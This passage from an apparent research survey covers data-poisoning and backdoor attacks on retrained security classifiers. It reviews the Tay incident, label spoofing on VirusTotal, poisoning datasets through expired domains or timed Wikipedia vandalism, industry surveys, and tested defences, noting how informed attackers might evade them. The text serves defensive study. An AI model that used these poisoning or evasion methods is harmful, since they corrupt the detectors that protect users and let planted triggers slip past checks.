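The catalogue has stronger evidence that the model changed in the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay used its conversations as training data. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to feed it abusive language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they wrote. According to MITRE, Tay then began to produce similar language unprompted in conversations with other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The attackers needed no technical knowledge of the model. But Tay was not a classifier,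 and its behaviour got worse for everyone, whereas a backdoor has a selective effect.

### Making antivirus engines mislabel harmless apps

Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal normally can't choose its label. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe a partial exception they call label spoofing. They took harmless Android apps and added a small file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious, placing it where the app never uses it. The apps behaved as before, but the engines flagged them as malicious.

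The researchers uploaded to VirusTotal 160 apps to which they had added a file. All were flagged, by an average of 13 of the 62 engines, which is well above the thresholds that many researchers use to label a file malicious. As a control, the team submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without additions. No engine flagged any of these, so the added file caused the detections. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at the team's request.

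Lan and colleagues simulated the next step, training on mislabelled apps, to avoid contaminating shared data any further. They trained several detectors on about 32,000 apps, half of them malicious, and labelled some harmless apps as malicious. Mislabelling 1% of the training set did modest or uncertain damage to overall accuracy. With the detectors set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless apps, a model built from decision trees caught 84% of malware, down from 85% without the mislabelled apps. A neural network caught 43%, down from 55%, but its results varied by more than 13 percentage points between runs.

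A second attack targeted a single app, TikTok. When the detectors were allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, five mislabelled near-copies of TikTok, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make the tree model and a linear model flag the real app in every run. At a stricter limit of 0.1%, five copies had no effect on either model. With 100 copies, the tree model flagged TikTok in 80% of runs, but the linear model never did, even with 1,000. A vendor would probably choose a limit closer to 0.1%, since false alarms on 1% of harmless apps would annoy a lot of customers.

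The attacker in this study needs some knowledge of the detector's features but not access to the detector. The added file has to be in a part of the app that the detector's software ignores, or the retrained model could learn to associate the label with the file itself. Lan and colleagues confirmed that three published feature sets ignore the folder they used, but a company's private feature set might not ignore it.

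Label spoofing also has limited use for most malware authors, because it gets harmless apps labelled as malicious and they want malicious files to pass as harmless. It suits someone who wants to damage a competitor's app. In principle, an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor that causes false alarms, by giving every mislabelled app a pattern found in the competitor's products. The researchers tested only general damage and the attack on one chosen app.

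### What it costs to enter a public dataset

Companies that train on public datasets may be easier to attack. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption or a name for each picture, so everyone who uses one has to download the pictures themselves. If a website's domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of poisoning image datasets by buying expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05% for LAION-400M and at least 0.61% for FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of celebrity faces. Older datasets are generally cheaper to poison because more of their domains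 have expired. Even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its makers took nearly a year to compile it and some domains expired in that time.

The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of that address's requests to the domains were for that dataset. Even under these strict rules, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

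The researchers also tested the attack on a model they trained themselves. They chose images hosted on domains that together cost at most $1,000, and replaced 1,000 of these images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. An image-and-text model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both tests used targeted poisoning without a trigger. An attacker can't edit the captions but still has some choice of labels, because they can buy the domains of pictures that already have suitable captions.

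Another attack depends on timing. Wikipedia bans automated copying of its live pages but publishes full snapshots, starting a new one on the 1st and 20th of each month. It copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace and posts its progress online, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article and vandalise the page shortly before. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot permanently. Outsiders rarely know a company's retraining schedule, but Wikipedia's snapshot schedule is public.

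Both attacks can affect updates as well as first versions. If a company downloads content from the same list of addresses for each update, a later version may contain poison even if the earlier ones were clean. However, the main users of these datasets train image and language models. Vendors of malware detectors don't train on Wikipedia, so for security classifiers the prices only suggest that poisoning a small share of a large collection can be cheap.

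Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose. In CC3M, a list of about three million images, they found one domain whose new owner served different images, but that owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they checked a sample of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious.

### No confirmed backdoor among these cases

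| Case | Did the attacker's data enter? | Did they change the model? | Did they install a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gmail, 2017–2018 | Reports reached Google, but their use in training is unclear | Unknown | No sign of one |
| VirusTotal variants, 2020 | Yes, with labels | Plausible, but without measurements | No sign of one |
| Label spoofing | Yes, 160 apps on VirusTotal | Only in simulation | No |
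| Expired domains | Possible, but the researchers served no poison | Only in the researchers' own model | No |

None of the incidents above is a confirmed backdoor in a deployed classifier. The July 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue gives training data poisoning the status "Realized", but this doesn't show that attackers have planted backdoors this way. The category also includes poisoning that lowers performance or introduces bias, and the Tay incident alone would justify the status.

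A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Confirming one would require the trigger, the poisoned examples and a clean model for comparison, and usually only the company running the classifier could assemble all three. The company would first have to suspect a backdoor, which is difficult because a backdoor hardly affects ordinary accuracy. A company that did find one might also prefer not to disclose it.

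Attackers may also have had little need for backdoors. Bursztein describes underground services that test malware against all the antivirus products, and others that repackage malicious documents until nothing detects them and offer a warranty. A criminal who can buy these services doesn't have to wait for a vendor's next update. Backdoors would become more attractive if evasion became harder, or if an attacker wanted one trigger to protect many future programs.

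Two studies from 2026 found that poisoned fine-tuning data can also plant backdoors in the classifiers that screen requests to language models, so companies that train these classifiers have reason to watch their training data, as security vendors do.

### What tests have revealed about deployed detectors

In the malware experiments, not knowing which features the classifier used was among the greatest obstacles for an attacker. Tests on commercial products suggest that companies can't always keep these features secret. MITRE records several such tests, all of which were aimed at evasion.

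In one study, Kaspersky's machine-learning team attacked the company's antivirus product. The product extracts features from each file on the customer's computer and sends them to a model on the company's servers. The team reverse-engineered the customer's software to learn which features the model uses, including header fields, section statistics and text strings. They then labelled files with the product's verdicts, trained a surrogate model on them and altered malware until the surrogate no longer detected it. Most of the altered files also evaded the real product. The researchers had no access to the model's internals, but as Kaspersky employees they may have known better than an outsider where to look.

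Other companies revealed more than the features their models used. Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of delivered messages. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the filter and used the scores to train a working copy of the model. The copy helped them write malicious emails that the real filter rated as safe. Researchers at Skylight Cyber studied Cylance's malware detector through public talks, patent filings and a detailed logging mode, and found a string of text that made the detector accept malicious files.

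These tests show how an attacker could build a good surrogate for the current version of a detector. The surrogate would help the attacker choose a trigger, but the researchers never tried to influence the detector's next version. Kaspersky's case matters most for backdoors because the features were recovered from software on every customer's computer, so a skilled outsider might recover them too.

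An ordinary security failure can also expose the data. In 2020 an outside researcher found that anyone could register an account on a private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. The repository contained keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. The researcher changed nothing. An intruder with the same access to the company's code would not be a data-only attacker.

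### How worried companies are, and what they have seen

Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and asked each which attack on machine learning would affect its business most. Poisoning was the most common choice, picked by ten. Only six were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst thought the subject looked futuristic compared with phishing and ordinary malware. The researchers suspect that poisoning came first partly because the chatbot Tay was so well known, so the ranking may reflect publicity more than experience.

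In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), 17.3% of 139 practitioners reported that someone had circumvented their AI systems at least once. Only five people described something that was recognisably an attack on machine learning, and two of them described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. As insiders who controlled the labels, these employees needed no knowledge of the model.

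A third participant described retraining data that had accidentally damaged a malware classifier. Because of a badly configured filter, one malware family was so common in the new data that the updated model performed worse than the previous one, which affected the deployment. The account is brief and anonymous, but it shows that an unbalanced batch can get through a real company's checks and change the next version of the model, which the VirusTotal case does not establish.

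Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant said most often that outsiders had no access to their training data. Others saw no motive for an attack. The 15 participants from IT security companies rated backdoors as significantly more relevant than the other participants did, perhaps because their employers face determined opponents and collect files from strangers.

### Whether the access assumed in research is realistic

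Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tested the claim about access in a later survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems third parties could reach. Not everyone answered every question.

| What third parties can reach | Share of the 271 participants |
|---|---|
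| Training data | 6.6% |
| Training data and the deployed model's inputs | 4.7% |
| The deployed model's inputs | 39.5% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% |
| The model itself | 7.7% |

A backdoor attacker needs the combination in the second row, which about 13 participants reported. White-box attackers, who are common in experiments, would also seldom have the access they need, since few companies let outsiders see the model.

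The 4.7% figure probably understates how many companies have training data that an outsider could poison. The question was about access to the training data, and 71.6% of participants answered that third parties had none. An engineer at an email provider could truthfully give that answer, although anyone can send an email that the provider might later train on. The researchers point out that someone could also tamper with public data before a company collects it. Among participants who reported no third-party access, only 47.1% used no public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources.

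Grosse and colleagues also compared these sources with the assumptions in 32 publications on backdoors. In twenty of the publications, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other twelve, less than 10%. Among the practitioners, 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most 10.7% took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, the range that most of the publications assumed. Even this comparison overstates how much data an attacker could alter, because nobody controls all the public data a company uses.

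The criticism applies to only some of the experiments described earlier. When Li and colleagues measured how long backdoors last, they poisoned 10% of a batch by default, which few outsiders could manage. The main malware attacks needed about 1% or less, and *Narcissus* needed 0.05%. For these attacks, the assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and control of features are more doubtful than the assumed amount of poison.

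Companies also allowed query access less often than many attacks require, and they tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. In the survey, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 17% allowed more than 100,000 or set no limit. The *RAMP* attack on malware detectors needed at least 320,000 scores, so it would be feasible only against the last group, and only if the product showed scores and not just verdicts.

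Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties. For them, a backdoor in the supplier's model may be a more realistic danger than one in their own retraining data.

Only 13.7% of the participants worked in cybersecurity, and the results group companies that collect files or messages from strangers with companies that record their own measurements. Averages over such a group obscure large differences, such as those between a hospital that trains on its own clinical data and a malware vendor that buys files in bulk.

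The access figures also leave out how often companies retrain. An outsider who can supply 1% of each batch gets twelve attempts a year at a company that updates monthly and one at a company that updates annually. Frequent updates would also let the attacker see the result of each attempt sooner, though a successful backdoor might fade sooner too.

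## Tests of defences in the retraining process

A company can try to stop a backdoor when it collects data, selects training examples, trains the model, or just before it releases the new version. Acting early can keep poisoned data out of the archive, where it might affect every later update. If the company acts late, it already has a model whose behaviour it can examine.

### Tracing data

Administrative measures cost the least. Bursztein advises limiting how much any small group of users can contribute, which forces an attacker to control more accounts, although criminals can buy accounts in bulk. A company that records who submitted each file, and when, can respond to the discovery of one poisoned file by examining everything else from the same source, deleting it and retraining, though the records don't prevent an attack. Wang and Feizi suggest combining this kind of tracing with a defence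 that makes attacks take longer, so that an attacker who succeeds gets little use out of the backdoor.

Wang and Feizi's own defence, temporal aggregation, relies on the date when the company first saw each file, which an attacker can't backdate.

### Letting models from different periods vote

In temporal aggregation, the company trains a separate model on the data from each period, and the most recent models vote on every input. At each update, the company trains one new model and drops the oldest from the vote.

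Suppose that five models, each trained on data from a different period, classify files by majority vote, and that without poisoning all five would classify a certain file as malicious. If the attacker was active only in the last two periods, at most two models have trained on poisoned data, and the other three still form a majority. If the attacker was active in the last three periods, the three models trained on those periods could outvote the other two.

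In general, let $k$ be the number of voting models and $\tau$ the number of recent periods that the attacker may have poisoned. Let $V_y$ be the number of votes for label $y$ among the models that finished training before the attack began. The verdict $y$ is certain to stand if, for every other label $y'$,

$$V_y \ge V_{y'} + \min(\tau, k) + b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a tie would go to $y'$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, two poisoned periods give $3 \ge 0 + 2 + b$, which holds either way. Three give $2 \ge 0 + 3 + b$, which doesn't.

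The guarantee holds however many files the attacker adds or removes, and whatever the attacker knows. It also covers malware with a trigger, as long as enough of the older models recognise it as malicious. The spam-filter attacker described earlier sent all 2,000 newsletters within one 13-week period, so the attack could corrupt only one vote in five, and the model that cast it would leave the vote after five updates.

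Each model can also learn from several periods, which gives it more data but spreads the poison to more models. If each model learns from three periods, poison from two consecutive periods gets into four models instead of two.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017, in 41 categories such as politics and travel. They simulated monthly updates and, from the 37th month onwards, used models trained only on earlier months to classify each month's headlines. With 24 voting models, each trained on a single month, the guarantee covered a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and a sizeable share against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the votes of clean models and did not run any attacks.

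The loss of accuracy was small, but the baseline was only 54%, and the test suited the method unusually well. News changes so quickly that a model trained on the latest month alone was slightly more accurate overall than one trained on the latest twelve. For travel headlines, though, accuracy rose from 52% with one month of data to 62% with twelve. Malware detectors are probably more like the travel category, since vendors collect huge archives to cover rare and old software. Splitting their training data by month could therefore reduce accuracy substantially.

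Training takes hardly any more computation, because the company still trains one model per update. Every input must go through all the voting models, although they can share most of their computation if they differ only in their last layers. The main weakness is that even a unanimous vote of 24 monthly models guarantees nothing against an attacker who has been active for more than a year.

Other voting schemes divide the data by file instead of by date, and their guarantees hold only up to a certain number of poisoned examples. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, cite one that used 250 models on CIFAR-10 and could guarantee half of its predictions only if no more than nine images were added or removed. The *Narcissus* attack on the same dataset used 25 poisoned images. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues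 also argue that defences with guarantees reduce accuracy too much for security products, which can tolerate very few false alarms.

### Filtering out unusual files

Filters look for poisoned examples before training and usually offer no guarantee. In their original malware study, Severi and colleagues tested three filters against their attack on EMBER. The attacker used the 17 editable features and poisoned 6,000 files, or 1% of the training set. The defender had a small set of clean, labelled files and knew that the attacker would choose influential features, so the filters considered only the 32 most important features.

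The isolation forest repeatedly splits the files at random values and treats a file as unusual if it is alone after only a few splits. Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which the benign files vary and removes the 15% that stand out most along it. The third filter, the clustering method HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups, because files with the same trigger should lie close together.

The table shows results for the LightGBM detector. The last two columns give the share of triggered malware it caught before and after filtering.

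| Trigger values | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59.4% | 99.2% |
| Rarest values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Rarest values | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59.4% | 74.2% |
| Common, weakly indicative values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 55.8% | 99.2% |
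| Common, weakly indicative values | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Common, weakly indicative values | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 55.8% | 70.6% |
| Blended into normal software | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Blended into normal software | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| Blended into normal software | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83.2% | 84.3% |

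The isolation forest worked almost perfectly against the two simpler kinds of trigger but found hardly any files with the blended trigger, whose combinations of values also occur in genuine programs. The results were similar for the neural network, EmberNN, where it removed all 6,000 poisoned files for each simpler trigger but only 175 for the blended one. Spectral signatures removed only 904 of the blended-trigger files for EmberNN, yet detection rose from 85% to 97%, so the number of poisoned files removed is an imperfect measure of how well a filter works.

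The filter removes 11,000 of the about 300,000 benign files in the training set. These are the most unusual ones, such as custom programs and old versions of software, so the new detector might raise more false alarms on files like them. The table doesn't measure this effect.

The isolation forest's success also depended on how well the defender guessed which features the attacker would use. A few unusual values are hard to detect among thousands of ordinary ones, and the isolation forest found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it considered all 2,351 features. When it used all the features of Android apps and PDFs, it found none of the poisoned apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs.

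### Filtering without trusted files

The original study assumed that security companies often have trusted files from internal sources. In 2024, Severi and colleagues argued against taking this for granted, because experts have to analyse each file to verify it. Their newer filter needs no trusted files.

The defender fits a decision tree to find the most important features (16 for malware) and groups the benign files by their values for these features. The largest group usually contains at least half of the training set, and the method assumes that it is clean. The defender trains a model on this group and all the malicious files, then measures the model's error on each of the other groups. They add the groups with the lowest error to the training set, 5% of the groups at a time, and retrain the model after each addition. Poisoned groups should be among the last added, because a model that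 hasn't learned the trigger will have a high error on them.

In the simplest version, the defender stops after accepting 80% of the groups and discards the rest. In a refined version, the defender also measures how much the model's error on a group changes when that group is added to the training set, and discards groups whose error drops by an abnormally large amount. Severi and colleagues tested this on a tenth of EMBER with LightGBM. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over only two runs of each attack.

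| Poisoning rate | Simpler triggers, no defence | Simpler triggers, filtered | Blended trigger, no defence | Blended trigger, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 1.5% |

This is considerably better than the isolation forest, which had failed against blended triggers, but it came with a false-alarm rate of 2.0% to 2.4% on benign files.

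To avoid discarding so many good files, Severi and colleagues also tried keeping the suspicious groups and overwriting their most important features with values from accepted files. False alarms fell to 1.7–1.8%, but the protection was poor. With the blended trigger and 2% poisoning, the attack succeeded 36% of the time, nearly twice as often as with no defence.

Overwriting worked better on the botnet traffic from CTU-13. The attack on a gradient boosting model there succeeded 51% to 88% of the time without a defence, at most 11% of the time with overwriting, and at most 6.5% of the time when the defender discarded the last 20% of groups. Discarding sometimes harmed the detector, whose F1 score ranged from 86% to 97% depending on the poisoning rate, compared with 91% to 95% with overwriting.

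### Separating drift from an attack

A filter that removes unusual examples may also remove the ones the company most needs, because new software and new malware look unusual too. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to separate genuine drift from triggered inputs to an intrusion detector that they assumed already contained a backdoor.

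Their test adds noise to an input by replacing some of its most important features with values from another example. If the input depends on a trigger to look benign, enough noise should break the trigger and change the verdict. The model's score should change less for an unfamiliar but genuine input, and least for a familiar one. The test measures the average percentage change in the score for "malicious" as noise increases.

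For network traffic, Yudin and colleagues converted the bytes of each session into a small image and trained ResNet-18 on the images. The sessions came from four harmless applications and four botnets, with one of these eight sources left out of training to represent drift. The attacker used Severi and colleagues' methods to put a 100-byte trigger into 5% of the benign sessions. When Gmail was left out and the noise replaced 100 features, the score changed by about 225% for triggered traffic, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When Tinba, a botnet, was left out, the test still distinguished triggered traffic from the rest but couldn't distinguish Tinba from familiar traffic.

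Tools built for only one of the two problems did worse. DUBIOUS, an earlier detector of triggered inputs, caught 96% of them but made errors on 32% of all inputs, mostly by rejecting harmless traffic. With Gmail as the unfamiliar source, its error rate rose to 72%. On Android apps, the drift detector CADE couldn't reliably separate triggered apps from drifting ones. Yang, Lie and Papernot later showed that an attacker can evade CADE.

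The noise test also separated the groups on Android, where triggered apps changed most and drifting apps second most. But the test is slow because the company has to run 100 altered copies of each network session at every noise level, and 10,000 copies of each app.

Checking whether a file's score changes when its trigger is broken has limited use for cleaning a new batch. If the current detector has no backdoor yet, breaking the trigger won't change the score, so the company would first have to train a trial version on the suspect batch. Even then, the attacker's uploads in a clean-label attack are harmless programs that should still look fairly benign without the trigger. The test therefore seems better suited to catching triggered malware after release and keeping it out of the next batch.

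### Comparing images with a few clean ones

A filter from November 2026 handles natural variety differently. In Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and keeps 30 trusted images of each class. Let $h_i$ be the model's internal features for training image $i$, and $h_j^r$ those for trusted image $j$ of the same class. The method finds the mixture of trusted images that comes closest to image $i$ and keeps what is left over:

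$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

A large remainder $r_i$ may only mean that the image is unusual. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their remainders should point in the same direction. The method looks for classes with an exceptionally strong common direction and removes the images that lie far along it.

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks, four of them clean-label, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence, which excluded three of the clean-label attacks from the two larger datasets. On average, the filter found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on each dataset and wrongly removed between 0.2% and 2% of the clean ones. Models retrained from scratch on the remaining images had an average attack success rate below 1%. When the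 training set contained no poison, the filter removed nothing.

Compared with perfect removal of the poison, overall accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy on the targeted class was two to four points lower. The defender also needs 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet's 200.

These results are impressive for images, but the method wouldn't work for a malware detector without modification. To decide whether a class is suspicious, it compares the strength $U_c$ of the class's common direction with the median over all classes:

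$$Z_c = \frac{U_c - \text{median}(U)}{\text{median}\,|U - \text{median}(U)|}.$$

By default, a class counts as suspicious if $Z_c$ exceeds 10. With only two classes, benign and malicious, the median lies halfway between their values and $Z_c$ can never exceed 1, so the filter would never remove anything. When this check was omitted, the filter removed about half or more of the clean images.

### Changing the training

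A company can train in a way that makes the backdoor less likely to last, instead of removing poisoned examples. The triangular learning-rate schedule discussed earlier is one example. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes another, called Trapping and Removing. The defender adds a small side branch that connects the input of a neural network directly to its last layer. A trigger is usually simpler than the patterns that distinguish cats from dogs, so the branch tends to learn it first. Additional terms in the training loss then push the branch and the main network to make different predictions. After training, the defender deletes the branch, which removes most of the backdoor.

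The defender needs no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger, but has to control the training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 94.5% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. The success rate of *Narcissus*, one of the ten, fell from 99% to 0.3%. By default, 10% of the training set was poisoned, much more than an outsider could normally supply. With a smaller network, the defence increased training time from 18 minutes to about 22.

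The size of the branch can matter a lot. Against WaNet, which warps the image slightly, the standard branch of two blocks reduced the attack's success rate to 1.3%, while branches of one or three blocks left it above 80%. Simple patches did not cause this problem. The standard size follows from the structure of the main network, but a company that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether this size works against that trigger. A company also can't attach a branch to a decision-tree model, because such models have no layers.

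### Inspecting the new version before release

Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors, so a useful inspection has to search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method for images, calculates the smallest change that would move inputs into each class and flags the classifier if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. Like the filter in *SCR*, it has little to compare when there are only two classes. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) note in *PBP* that the Jigsaw Puzzle attack, whose trigger works only for one malware family, evaded both Neural Cleanse and another inspection method, MNTD.

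In October 2026, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues designed an inspection for network monitors (*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*). They used a neural network with five hidden layers and the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, which describes each connection with more than 80 features. Poisoning 0.001% of the training data could be enough for an effective backdoor, particularly when the trigger was an unusual timing between packets.

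The inspector takes malicious connections and changes one feature at a time, looking for the smallest change that makes the model classify most of the connections as benign. Clean models also react strongly to some features, so this search alone is misleading. In one test, it ranked the poisoned feature only 21st. The inspector therefore trains a second model of the same design on a small trusted part of the data, repeats the search, and ranks the features by how differently the two models react to them.

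With this comparison, the poisoned feature came first in two of the three published examples and second in the other. But the scores are relative to the largest difference found, so even a clean model will normally have some feature at the top of the list. Spelter and colleagues don't report a ranking for a clean model, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. All three examples also used single-feature triggers, and a trigger spread over 17 features might not show up when the inspector changes only one. Real drift is also likely to complicate the comparison, because the new version should differ from a model trained on older, trusted data.

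Once the inspector identifies the trigger, the company can find the poisoned examples and retrain without them, or try to repair the model. Spelter and colleagues removed the neurons that reacted most to the trigger and fine-tuned the rest of the network on new clean data.

| Share of training data poisoned | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
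| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

The repair was least effective at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the attack always succeeded. The paper doesn't explain why. The result comes from one dataset and one type of model, but if it holds up, an attacker who uses just enough poison would have an advantage over one who uses more.

Other repairs don't require the company to find the trigger first. Selective Amnesia fine-tunes a network on wrong labels until it can no longer perform its task and the backdoor no longer works, then retrains it for the task on clean data. Severi and colleagues adapted this method to the botnet detector. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, the method didn't stop the attack. With 5%, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% it still didn't stop the attack completely.

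*PBP* reports much better results with clean data equal to only 1% of the training set. The defender uses this data to identify neurons whose activity seems abnormal, then reverses the direction of their updates while fine-tuning the network. In tests on EMBER and a collection of Android apps, this reduced the success rates of both Severi and colleagues' original attack and Jigsaw Puzzle from as much as 100% to almost zero. The two repairs were tested on different data and attacks, so the methods may not account for all of the difference in results. Even 1% can be expensive to obtain, since a company that trains on ten million files would need 100,000 that it trusts.

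### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks designed before the defence existed. An attacker who knows how a company screens its data can prepare for it, and the results for the blended trigger give a rough idea of how much this helps. Without a filter, an attacker who could edit 17 features did best against LightGBM by using common values, which hid 44% of triggered malware. The isolation forest reduced this to less than 1%. If the attacker expected the filter and chose the blended trigger, about 16% stayed hidden. The filter still removed well over half of the attacker's success, but far less than it did against an unprepared attacker.

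This probably overstates how much an informed attacker has to give up. When Utomo and colleagues combined less extreme trigger values with malware-like files, their attack mostly got past a similar filter and lost little of its strength.

The most direct tests are in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. It considers three attackers who know the defence, the network's architecture and all the clean training data, but can't influence the training. Each uses a surrogate model to design faint triggers, different for every image, that are meant to defeat the defence's side branch.

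| Attacker's aim | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poison slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keep the side branch from learning the poison | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make poisoned images resemble clean ones internally | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The triggers had worked as intended on the surrogate. In the second case, for example, the side branch learned the backdoor much less well than the main network did. But the triggers no longer worked as intended when the defender trained a new network from different random weights. Here the surrogate was a poor guide to how the triggers would behave on the target, even though the attacker knew almost everything about it.

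These attackers tuned their triggers to a single training run, but a more careful attacker could look for triggers that work across many runs. It may be easier to build a copy of the defence, try existing kinds of trigger on it and upload whichever gets through. An attacker could build this copy because the rule for choosing the size of the branch is public, and WaNet defeated branches that were one block too small or too large.

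Severi and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their 2024 filter but didn't test it. An attacker could build the trigger partly from unimportant features, so that the poisoned files no longer form a group in the important features. The researchers expect this would also weaken the attack. Knowing that the defender uses temporal aggregation helps only an attacker who is willing to keep poisoning the data long enough to corrupt about half of the votes.

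### Secrecy as a defence

Keeping a classifier's architecture secret seems to give it little protection, since attacks prepared on a surrogate of a different type often transferred well. Keeping the training data secret had mixed results. On EMBER, a fifth of the data was almost as useful to an attacker as all of it, but the Jigsaw Puzzle attack sometimes became much weaker when the attacker had only a tenth. A company that buys its training files from public platforms can't hide most of them.

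Hidden features are a more serious obstacle, as Suciu and colleagues' targeted attacks showed. Severi and colleagues consider it partly justified to assume that attackers know the features, because the fixed structure of executable files makes some of them easy to guess. A company could add features that don't follow from the file format, such as a reputation score, and calculate them on its own servers. Any feature it calculates on customers' computers is much less secret, as Kaspersky's test of its own product showed.

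No experiment has measured the value of a secret retraining schedule, but temporal aggregation shows one way it could help. Suppose an attacker can upload files for only two weeks. If both weeks fall within one collection period, the poison reaches one model, but an attacker who knows when the next period begins can time the uploads to span both periods and corrupt two models. Keeping the dates secret takes almost no effort, although outsiders can estimate them from the dates of past releases.

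Several of these defences depend on trusted files, and preventing attackers from adding their own files to the trusted set matters more than keeping the set secret. Knowing which files a company trusts gives an attacker some help in designing a trigger. But if an attacker gets a triggered file accepted as trusted, it could make the poison look normal to the filter, and the company would then use that file when it tries to repair the model.
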